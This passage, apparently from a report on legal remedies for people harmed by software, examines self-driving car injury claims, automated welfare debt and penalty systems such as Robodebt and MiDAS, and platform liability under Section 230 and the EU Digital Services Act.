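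These deals hide the amount paid, so a family that doesn't know what Tesla paid over Story's death has a harder time judging an offer it receives. They also hide evidence, which is probably more important. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, but court orders and settlement terms often stop the lawyers from sharing what they find. And because a settlement isn't a ruling, later claimants can't cite it as precedent. But if a jury finds a design defective, later claimants can sometimes hold the company to that finding without proving it again.

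Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and causes a $300,000 injury. A lawyer would take a third of what she recovers. Without evidence from earlier cases, he puts her chances at 25 percent and expects to spend $50,000 on experts and $40,000 worth of his own time. On the formula for contingency fees given earlier, he expects to lose $52,500, so he turns her down. If engineers' emails from an earlier case raised her chances to 60 percent and cut the costs to $20,000 and his time to $30,000, he would expect to make $22,000. A secret settlement that keeps such emails from the next injured person can therefore leave that person without a lawyer.

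Keeping a settlement secret weakens deterrence mainly by making later claims rarer. It has little effect in the settled case itself, because the company knows what it paid.

There are still good reasons to allow confidential settlements. Some injured people want privacy, and a company may pay extra for silence. *Benavides* took more than six years to reach a verdict, and Story's daughter had no duty to spend that long gathering evidence for strangers. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act offers a compromise. It forbids courts to conceal information about a public hazard and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Under a rule like this, the parties could keep the settlement amount secret but not a defect that might kill someone else.

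A settlement doesn't bind regulators or journalists. Bloomberg reconstructed Story's death partly from videos and photos obtained through public-records requests. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after her death and escalated it in 2026. The agency said that in crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras until immediately before impact. Later claimants can use such findings as a starting point, though they still need evidence about their own crash.

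### People whom these claims leave out

Most crashes are much less serious than these. In July 2026 a human driver in Los Angeles hit and badly hurt a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo robotaxi. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, one Waymo rider reported a moderate injury and another a minor one. The human driver is the obvious person for the riders to claim against, and insurers settle thousands of such claims without a lawsuit because the rules about crossing into oncoming traffic are well known.

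Claims about software have no such rules of thumb. Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, alleges that in February 2025 a passenger opened a Waymo's door into her path while a second Waymo was moving into the bicycle lane. She says she hit the door and was thrown into the second car. Hanki needed emergency treatment. Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* (2026) reports that her complaint, which no court has yet ruled on, blames a system that was supposed to warn the passenger about approaching cyclists. A cyclist who only sprained her wrist would have to prove the same things about the warning system to recover perhaps $4,000. She could go to small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500 without lawyers, but she would have to explain the software to the judge herself. Her best hope may be that Waymo settles because a small payment would cost less than contesting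 the claim.

Herzberg was homeless, but her husband and daughter could claim for her death. If she had had no family, Uber might have owed little more than the cost of a funeral, for the same reasons as in the case of the retired widower killed by his insulin pump.

Some injured immigrants have a valid claim but are afraid to pursue it. Those without legal status can generally sue for an injury in the US, and California bars evidence about immigration status in such cases. But a claim starts with a police report and a hospital record, and later the claimant has to give her name and answer questions under oath. Someone who fears deportation may decide the money isn't worth the risk, especially if others in her household also lack legal status.

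Passengers may also have agreed to arbitration. Gino Wilkins worked for Cruise but was riding as a customer when he was injured in one of its cars. In July 2026 a California appeals court sent his claim to arbitration because he had pressed a button to continue past a screen that linked to the terms of service. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) notes that those terms filled about 31 phone screens and first warned about arbitration on the third. Wilkins can still win money, but an arbitrator's decision is usually private, so later passengers may learn as little from it as from a secret settlement.

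### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is injured. The injured person has to prove that the car caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

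The insurer is much better placed to have that second argument. It can afford experts, and if the same software has injured 200 people, it can pool 200 small claims that would each be too expensive to pursue alone. If it recovers nothing, it can charge more to insure that car model, which gives the manufacturer some reason to fix the problem.

The woman in San Francisco would have had a simpler case under this rule. The rule covers accidents that a self-driving car only partly causes, and it treats a chain of connected accidents as one, so she would not have needed to show exactly why the car started moving again. For harm that only the human driver caused, she could have claimed from Britain's fund for victims of untraced drivers.

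The rule would not have helped Herzberg's family, because it applies only to cars that can drive safely without anyone watching, and Uber's test car needed an operator. It also excludes the versions of Autopilot and FSD that Tesla sells to drivers, who must supervise them. In these cases the injured person would bring an ordinary claim against the driver, whose compulsory insurance in Britain has no upper limit for injuries to other people. Benavides's family could therefore have been paid without proving anything about Autopilot, but Tesla would have paid only if someone had sued it.

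A cyclist with a sprained wrist would benefit more, because she could claim her $4,000 without having to explain a warning system. She might still have trouble paying for legal advice, since people with small claims in England usually can't recover their lawyers' fees. A passenger like Wilkins would also be better protected. The act forbids any contract term that excludes or limits the insurer's liability, so a company couldn't use the terms in its app to take away his claim, although it might still try to send him to arbitration.

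The rule doesn't change who can claim for a death, so if a car killed someone with no eligible relatives or dependants, its insurer would still owe little. A migrant afraid to come forward would deal mainly with an insurer, which may be less frightening than going to court, but she would still have to hand over her name and medical records.

It also doesn't end secrecy, because an insurer and a manufacturer can settle their dispute as privately as Uber and Herzberg's family did. But the insurer can use what it learns in later claims, whereas an injured person typically sues only once. There is little experience to judge any of this by, because the government doesn't plan to have its full licensing system for self-driving cars running until late 2027.

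## Benefit claimants wrongly accused or cut off by software

People who live on public benefits are probably the least able to seek a remedy when software harms them. Few can afford a lawyer, and most lose too little to interest one who works for a share of the winnings. Some are afraid to complain because they pay their rent with money from the agency that made the mistake.

The defendant is also the state, which has powers that companies lack. A landlord who thinks a former tenant owes him money usually has to convince a court before he can take it from her wages. A benefits agency that thinks a claimant owes it money can often deduct it from her next payment or keep her tax refund without going to court first. She then has to bring the case herself and live without the money until she wins. The state may be immune from damages. If the state loses, the legislature can change the law, sometimes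 retroactively.

Even simple software can do this kind of damage. Of the five systems below, only the Dutch one used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past cases. The others applied fixed rules.

| System | Period | What the software did | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | Averaged people's earnings and raised debts | No |
| Job-seeker penalties, Australia | Since 2018 | Suspended or canceled payments for missed requirements | No |
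| Childcare benefit risk model, Netherlands | From 2013 until about 2019 | Scored applications to choose which ones staff should check | Yes |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013–2015 | Decided who had committed unemployment benefit fraud | No |
| Home-care algorithm, Arkansas | 2016–2018 | Set weekly hours of care from a nurse's questionnaire | No |

### How robodebt produced false debts

Australia pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits.

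Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses his job and claims benefit for the next 13. He truthfully reports no earnings while he is on benefit. The software spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so he seems to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real test), he seems to have received A$450 too much in each fortnight on benefit. Centrelink bills him for A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

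Centrelink first asked people to explain the discrepancy. If someone couldn't find old payslips, or never saw the letter, Centrelink treated the average as fact. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment that approved the latest settlement (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts.

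Income averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), which approved an earlier settlement, found that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits do casual or part-time work.

### Tribunal wins that helped one person at a time

Some claimants acted first, by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions at the time. Its members ruled many times that averaged income could not prove a debt. These first-level rulings applied only to the case being decided, and the tribunal did not publish them. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, but it generally accepted its losses and kept sending the same letters to other claimants.

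When the government lost this way, it gave up a debt of perhaps a few thousand dollars but kept a program that it expected to produce most of A$1.7 billion in savings over five years.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, looked for a test case that would settle the question for everyone. Early in 2019 it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, but Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. It then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about A$1,700 Centrelink had taken. Centrelink dropped her debt too, but she claimed interest on the money, which helped the case continue. In November 2019 the government agreed to a court order declaring her debt invalid. It had already announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

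It took more than four years to get a ruling the government couldn't ignore. A defendant can avoid a ruling in a test case by paying each claimant before judgment, and a claimant who needs the money has good reason to take it.

### The first settlement

In November 2019 the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action, which was harder for the government to end by dealing with claimants one at a time. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected, and it settled the class action that November. The court approved the deal in June 2021 and declared that debts based only on averages were invalid.

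Under the settlement, the government paid A$112 million. This money was for interest and also had to cover legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Divided among all 381,000 people who had paid, it would have come to less than A$300 each. According to Level 27 Chambers' summary, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, some of the six people who brought the case and whole categories of class members received none of it. Someone who had worried about a false debt for a year but had never paid any of it received no compensation for that distress.

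The evidence at the time did not seem to support a larger claim. Murphy thought the class could prove that officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" should usually be preferred to a conspiracy as an explanation.

### What the Royal Commission found

In August 2022 a newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, an official inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. It reported in July 2023. The social services department's own lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. The commission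 found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he has rejected.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that the class action's lawyers had not received this evidence because it was not relevant to the claim they had made. Yet they could hardly have made a stronger claim without the documents to support it.

The stronger claim was misfeasance in public office. This tort requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and would cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both possibilities. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to appeal against the first settlement because of the new evidence. The government settled before the hearing, and the court approved the deal on June 23, 2026.

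The government agreed to pay up to another A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme and A$13.5 million in legal costs. It did not admit liability, but in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called Robodebt "illegal and immoral" and blamed the former government. Governments find it easier to pay for their opponents' wrongdoing than for their own. If the 2022 election had gone the other way, there might have been no Royal Commission, and there would probably have been no second settlement.

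### Who shares the A$475 million

Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses.

| Person's situation | What they must prove | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Paid money toward a false debt and did not owe all of it | Nothing further | A$1,750 |
| Had a false debt, but paid nothing, or paid no more than they turned out to owe | Some further loss or injury | A$1,000 |
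| Received a letter, but the debt came from income details they supplied | Not eligible | None |
| Was close to someone who died | Several things, described below | None; individual assessment only |

Class members can receive more through an individual assessment. The scheme pays for financial losses, and it pays up to A$20,000 for distress resulting from those losses and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. One class member objected that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records. Beach expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents.

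About 125,000 people registered for the new Robodebt settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, and some who registered may not qualify. At least 300,000 people will get nothing from the new fund, although many received refunds and interest earlier. The judgment puts the registration rate at about 34 percent, apparently because it counts a smaller class.

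The first settlement had not required people to register, and an objector warned that many poor and marginalized class members wouldn't realize that they now had to. Beach accepted that some might struggle with anything that seemed official, but thought the registration rate was "neither impressively high nor troublingly low". He kept the requirement because the new scheme was more complicated.

The people who registered probably benefited because the others did not. The court's notice had suggested a payment of between A$750 and A$1,750 for people who had paid money, and the court set it at the top of that range. If all 381,000 of them had registered and taken A$1,750, the total could have reached A$667 million, far more than the fund holds. If the 125,000 all take that amount, the total will be about A$219 million, roughly half of what is left after deductions. The rest is for individual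 assessments, and anything unspent when the scheme ends goes back to the government, so a wrongdoer may save money when injured people fail to claim, even after a settlement.

### Relatives, the funder and the tax office

Jarrad Madgwick killed himself on May 30, 2019, hours after he received notice of a debt. In the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, his mother writes that officials waived the debt after she reported his death, and that the government then used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action.

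The 2026 settlement covers people who were in a "close personal relationship" with someone who died. This is broader than the lists of relatives in most American wrongful-death laws and could include an unmarried partner. But a claimant has to show that the false debt contributed to the death and that the death contributed to her own recognized psychiatric illness; grief alone doesn't qualify. The dead person's estate can claim for his losses and, if the debt contributed to his death, for the funeral.

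The appeal also needed a litigation funder. Omni Bridgeway had spent or committed about A$5.9 million by May 2026, and asked for A$71.25 million from the compensation fund. Beach accepted that nobody else was likely to have funded the case and that class members might otherwise have got nothing more. He still cut the commission to A$35 million, which is five or six times the outlay, depending on how one counts it. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported that the funder was challenging the decision. If it wins in full, about A$36 million less will be available for injured people.

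Claimants could also have lost part of their compensation to the government that was paying it. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, compensation like this can normally be taxed, and the government can sometimes recover other payments from it. The compensation could also have counted as income and reduced people's benefits. In one week of September 2026, Parliament passed a bill exempting the payments from several of these rules, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. The income tax exemption still needs legislation, which the government has promised by mid-2027.

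Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 and chose an individual assessment could wait 13 years.

SBS News puts the program's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to combine the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts with the two settlements. Nobody owed those debts, so the settlements alone, about A$660 million, are a better measure of the penalty. Taxpayers paid even that, so it probably did little to deter the people responsible. Beach observed that ministers and their departments took great risks while "insulated and detached from the consequences."

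### Job-seeker penalties

Another Australian system, the largely automated Targeted Compliance Framework, has since broken the law in a different way. It can suspend or cancel people's benefits if they don't do compulsory activities, such as attending appointments with employment services. About a million people on benefits have to do these activities, according to an advocacy group cited in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

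A law that took effect in 2022 required officials to consider whether canceling a payment was right in each case, but the software went on canceling payments automatically. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully as a result, and recommended a compensation scheme. The government had begun pausing the penalties in 2024. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, attributes the pause to an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy.

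Officials and a public watchdog stopped these penalties before any court did, and much sooner than with robodebt. Compensation has come more slowly. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for it, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Since the government evidently knows who these people are, it could pay each a basic sum without an application and let those with larger losses ask for more.

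The cancellations resumed that same month, on October 26. The responsible government department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving training. The Antipoverty Centre and several other groups replied in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), that the department hadn't shown how it would prevent unfair decisions. In a single year before the pause, the government had canceled more than 80,000 payments under these rules. People calling about unfair penalties routinely wait more than three hours. *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) adds that the system can still cancel payments "without human oversight."

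A claimant who appeals still has to support herself while she waits for a decision. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose unemployment benefit Centrelink granted in July 2025 and canceled two days later because he had not signed a job plan within 28 days of an interview. The tribunal's decision came almost a year later. For someone without savings, a correction after a year may be too late to save a tenancy.

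The government has still not committed to general safeguards for automated decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The article reports on a bill from independent MP Kate Chaney that would require human oversight and rights of review.

### When the state changes the law afterwards

Centrelink had also spent decades calculating some debts by income apportionment. When a payslip covers days in more than one benefit fortnight, this method spreads the pay across those days. It is more accurate than averaging a year's income, but it was unlawful for earnings before December 2020, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26*.

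This time, Parliament retroactively validated decisions that would have been invalid only because officials had used apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The law doesn't validate robodebt's averaging, and it leaves some existing common-law claims unaffected.

It also creates a scheme to pay people whose debts officials had calculated this way. According to a speech by a government MP, Mascarenhas, in *Strengthening Australia's social safety net*, anyone offered a payment keeps the right to sue over the use of apportionment for that debt unless they accept the money. That right may not be worth much once Parliament has declared the calculation valid.

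The law can reasonably be defended, because many of these people had been overpaid, and recalculating decades of debts when payslips were missing could have taken years and left some of them owing more. But it also let the government legalise an unlawful formula it had used for 30 years, which a company could not have done.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff could not see why an application had scored highly, so they could not explain the score to the parent.

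The model selected some of the families, but human decisions and the law caused most of the harm. Officials also opened group investigations without the model, often into parents who used the same childminding agency. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs herself, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so for years parents who sued were likely to lose.

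Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, was one of the first to act. She began challenging the authority in 2014, after it stopped the benefits of parents who used the agency. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 of these families and recommended compensation. Two members of parliament and several journalists kept pursuing the issue. The government resigned in January 2021, after a damning parliamentary inquiry.

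By then the government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had treated this way, regardless of how little they had lost. Parents with larger losses could ask for more. The government also canceled victims' public debts and paid off many private ones, so that creditors would not take the money. Later it added payments of €2,000 to €10,000 for each child, and €10,000 for some former partners.

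A flat payment of €30,000 spares parents from proving their losses, which helps those who lost their papers when they lost their homes. But it is far too much for a parent who lost €500 and far too little for one who lost a house and a career. It also gave almost anyone with a disputed benefit a reason to apply. Nearly 70,000 parents applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognized more than 40,000 as victims.

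The flat payments to those 40,000 parents come to about €1.2 billion, a small part of the total cost. The government first budgeted around €500 million for the whole recovery. By 2023 the estimate had passed €5 billion, and it has grown since, as the government pays for individual assessments, debt relief, payments to children and thousands of staff. Parents whose benefits stopped in 2014 waited about seven years for the €30,000, and some were still waiting for a full assessment in 2025. Courts have ordered the recovery agency to pay penalties for missing its own deadlines.

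Parents who missed the 2023 deadline are generally excluded, as are those the agency did not accept as victims. Some of the parents it rejected had probably repaid an ordinary overpayment, but others may have lost the documents that would show they were victims.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data. One part of the state paid the fine to another, and none of it went to parents. (A Dutch court had already stopped SyRI, a separate welfare-fraud scoring system, in 2020.)

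### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent her a questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, or gave an answer the programmers had classed as wrong, it could find her guilty of fraud without any human review. Like robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over a longer period, so a claimant seemed to have been paid in weeks when she had no work.

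The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had found jobs. The first sign of trouble might be a missing tax refund or a smaller paycheck. Michigan also charged a penalty of up to four times the benefit, so someone accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. In about 31,000 other cases, where staff had played some part, the error rate was about 44 percent. Human involvement seems to have helped, though false accusations were still very common. The difference may also reflect different kinds of cases.

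Lawyers at nonprofits and a university clinic were the first to act. They defended individuals, noticed the pattern, and in 2015 joined a union in helping to bring a federal lawsuit. The state stopped the fully automatic decisions that year. When it settled the suit in 2017, it agreed to review old cases, and it eventually refunded about $21 million.

Getting damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others filed a class action in September 2015, arguing that Michigan had violated its own constitution by taking their money without a fair hearing. The state replied that they had waited too long, because people suing it had to give notice within six months. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months started when the state took a person's money. If they had started when the state sent the notice of fraud, many people would have lost their claims before learning they could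 sue.

The state also argued that nobody could sue it for damages over a constitutional violation unless the legislature had allowed such suits. The court rejected that argument in July 2022, by four votes to three. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began.

About 3,000 of the 40,000 or more people the system had accused shared that settlement, which was for those whose money the state had taken. People who were so frightened by the accusation that they stopped claiming benefits, or who spent months fighting a penalty before the agency dropped it, generally got nothing.

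### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid home-care program pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people eat, wash and get out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to sort people into levels of care, each with a fixed number of hours, based on nurses' answers to a questionnaire. Some people gained hours, but many lost a large share of theirs. The state cut the hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and can't get out of bed alone, from 56 a week to 32.

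One Arkansas claimant knew at once that she had lost hours of care, but she could not find out why. The nurse who visited her could only say that the computer had decided. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, saw the pattern because many clients called with the same complaint. His lawsuit let him question the people who had built the system. The software did not account properly for diabetes or cerebral palsy, so it had miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, giving most of them too few. State officials had apparently not noticed the errors.

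Legal Aid of Arkansas receives money from the Legal Services Corporation, so it could not bring a class action. It sued for a few named clients and argued that the state had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public or inviting comments. In May 2018 a state judge agreed and barred the department from using the algorithm. Because the judge struck down the rule itself, everyone in the program benefited.

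The order stopping the algorithm came a little over two years after the first cuts, making Arkansas's redress the quickest of the American and Dutch cases. But it brought no money and did nothing for people who had already gone without care. Clients had described skipping meals, developing bedsores and lying in their own waste. Arkansas's constitution bars most claims for damages against the state. Even without that bar, people who can't work have no lost earnings to claim, so their cases would have been hard to finance.

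In 2019 the department replaced the algorithm with a different assessment system. The new system again cut some people's hours, and Legal Aid went back to court.

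## People harmed by what platforms remove, leave up or promote

Social media companies use software to decide which posts to delete and which to show to more people. A mistake can shut down the account a shopkeeper sells through, or spread a call to kill someone. Companies also pay people to look at the worst posts, and the work makes some of them ill.

People harmed in any of these three ways usually know they were harmed and which platform was involved, but few seem to get far in American courts. Of the 559 federal opinions on AI that Yu and Hutson studied, only 27 came from cases against platforms over software that ranks, recommends or moderates content. One reason is a statute that protects platforms whether they remove posts or leave them up.

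### The American immunity and the case for it

If a newspaper prints a defamatory letter, the person it defames can sue the newspaper as well as the writer. But under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, no website or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue its author, but ordinarily not Facebook. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, among other things.

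Congress was responding to two rulings from New York. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, which didn't review its forums, was not liable for a post it had no reason to know about. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. Together, the rulings made it safest for a company to moderate nothing.

The free-speech argument for immunity is that liability would lead platforms to delete posts that are valuable to readers but earn the platform little. Suppose a post earns a platform a tenth of a cent in advertising and is worth a dollar to its readers, but has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a $10,000 judgment. The expected cost is ten cents, so the platform deletes the post, although it is worth ten times that to its readers. Liability makes companies weigh the harm they do to others, but a platform would still ignore most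 of the good that speech does, because it can't charge for it. The first posts to go would probably be accusations against people who can afford lawyers. Anyone who disliked a post could threaten to sue, and the platform would have little reason to check whether the complaint was justified.

Defenders of the immunity say it has to cover recommendations too. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) argues that choosing what to highlight is a central part of publishing. If the immunity didn't cover those choices, he thinks, the law would protect little more than file storage. A platform with billions of posts has to put them in some order to show them to anyone.

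They also want cases to end early, because a website can spend a fortune defending a lawsuit even if it wins. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to give it immunity. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will now face long and costly suits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical of the ruling. Meta can afford a trial, but a volunteer who runs a discussion forum would probably delete a disputed post to avoid one.

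### Posts and accounts wrongly removed

In 2019 a group of LGBTQ video makers sued Google, which owns YouTube, alleging that YouTube's software and reviewers hid their videos from some viewers and stopped them from earning advertising money because of the makers' identity. A federal magistrate judge dismissed the case, *Divino Group v. Google*, in January 2021. The constitutional free-speech claim failed because YouTube is not part of the government. The judge held that Section 230 barred the state-law claims, including discrimination, because deciding how to display a video is a publisher's decision. Later versions of the complaint also failed.

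The court never learned whether the software treated LGBTQ videos differently. Google held the records that might have shown this. The applicants who sued Workday had a similar problem, but their case went far enough for them to demand records.

Section 230 can defeat even a claim that a platform broke its own agreement. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected such a claim from a Canadian news site whose Facebook account Meta had canceled. The Supreme Court had already declined to hear a suit by a man who said Facebook destroyed his pages and the income they brought him, according to Mealey's *High Court Won’t Review 9th Circuit Affirmance Of Dismissal Of Suit* (2025).

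Many people would not sue even without the immunity. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on Mark, a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infected groin because a nurse wanted pictures for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and Google closed his account. He lost his email, his phone number and years of family photos. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. Mark considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it would cost.

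Google has good reason to be cautious, because missing a real image of abuse could leave a child in danger. But once the police had cleared Mark, restoring his account would have taken Google almost no effort.

### Europe's right to an explanation and an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act has given users a cheaper way to challenge platforms' decisions since February 2024. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to explain which rule the user broke and whether software made the decision. The user then has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and software alone can't decide the appeal. If she loses, she can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. She pays little or nothing, and the platform usually pays the body's fee even if the platform wins. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules.

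Many people appear to use the first appeal, according to European Commission figures. In roughly the first two years, users challenged about 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million, without a lawsuit. The share of all removals that are mistakes may differ, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

Far fewer people go on to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. The largest differences between bodies probably come from how they treat a platform that doesn't respond. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, ruled against platforms in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but often by default because the platform had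 not supplied the post.

Platforms don't have to follow these bodies' rulings, but they do have to engage with the bodies in good faith and report how often they carry out the rulings. Published data on compliance is patchy. The first appeal also has problems. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence.

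Users can also go to court. In 2024 Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, won a small case in Amsterdam against X, which had made his account hard to find without properly explaining why. But most people who win an appeal get their account back without any money for the sales they lost in the meantime. Mark might have fared only a little better in Europe, because he would have had a right to reasons, but the appeal rules cover platforms that spread posts to the public, not private photo storage.

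People can also use these appeals when a platform leaves up a post they reported. American law provides no similar appeal for someone endangered by a stranger's post.

### When software recommends violence

*Force v. Facebook* (2019) was the leading American case on recommendations for several years. Relatives of Americans whom Hamas had attacked in Israel argued that Facebook's software had recommended Hamas's posts and supporters to people likely to be interested in them. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claims by two votes to one. The majority held that arranging other people's posts is publishing, even when algorithms make it more effective. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed, arguing that when Facebook suggests a friend or group to someone, the suggestion is Facebook's own message.

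The relatives would have had trouble even without Section 230. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of Nawras Alassaf, whom an Islamic State gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. A person aids and abets an attack only if he consciously and culpably takes part in it to help it succeed. The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services, but their software treated its posts like anybody else's. The Court held that failing to remove the posts was not enough, though it left open the possibility that a platform could be liable if it deliberately helped a terrorist group.

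*Taamneh* leaves some claims open, including negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care rather than whether it meant to help. For a negligence claim to succeed, a court would still have to find that a platform owes reasonable care to strangers whom its users might attack, and that the platform's carelessness caused the injury.

### The Rohingya refugees

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority in western Myanmar. Army attacks in 2017 drove hundreds of thousands of them from the country. Two refugees have sued Meta on behalf of others, seeking at least $150 billion. One had fled after the military detained her father in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

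The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) sets out how, on their account, software helped cause the violence:

1. Meta arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed, which brought tens of millions of people onto the platform.
2. Its software gave priority to posts that attracted likes, comments and shares, and hateful posts attracted more of them.
3. People who posted hate saw how much attention it got and posted more.
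4. Too few moderators could do anything about it, and users could report posts only in English.
5. The posts incited and helped to organize attacks on Rohingya villages.

The judges gave the example of a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. The software shows the false story to more people because it draws furious comments, so the user stops posting recipes.

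Decent evidence supports parts of this account. A report that Facebook commissioned concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough in Myanmar. Research elsewhere also suggests that social media can increase violence. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees rose on German social media, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, and that local internet outages weakened the connection. But a study of towns can't show whether a particular attack would have happened without Facebook. People in Myanmar had violently persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived, and a refugee would have to prove that the software made a difference to her own village.

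No court has examined that evidence. A trial judge dismissed the case because the refugees sued after a two-year time limit. They filed in 2021, which would have been too late even if the two years had started with Facebook's report. A refugee may know who burned her house, but to sue she would also have to find out what part a ranking algorithm in California played, and then hire an American lawyer.

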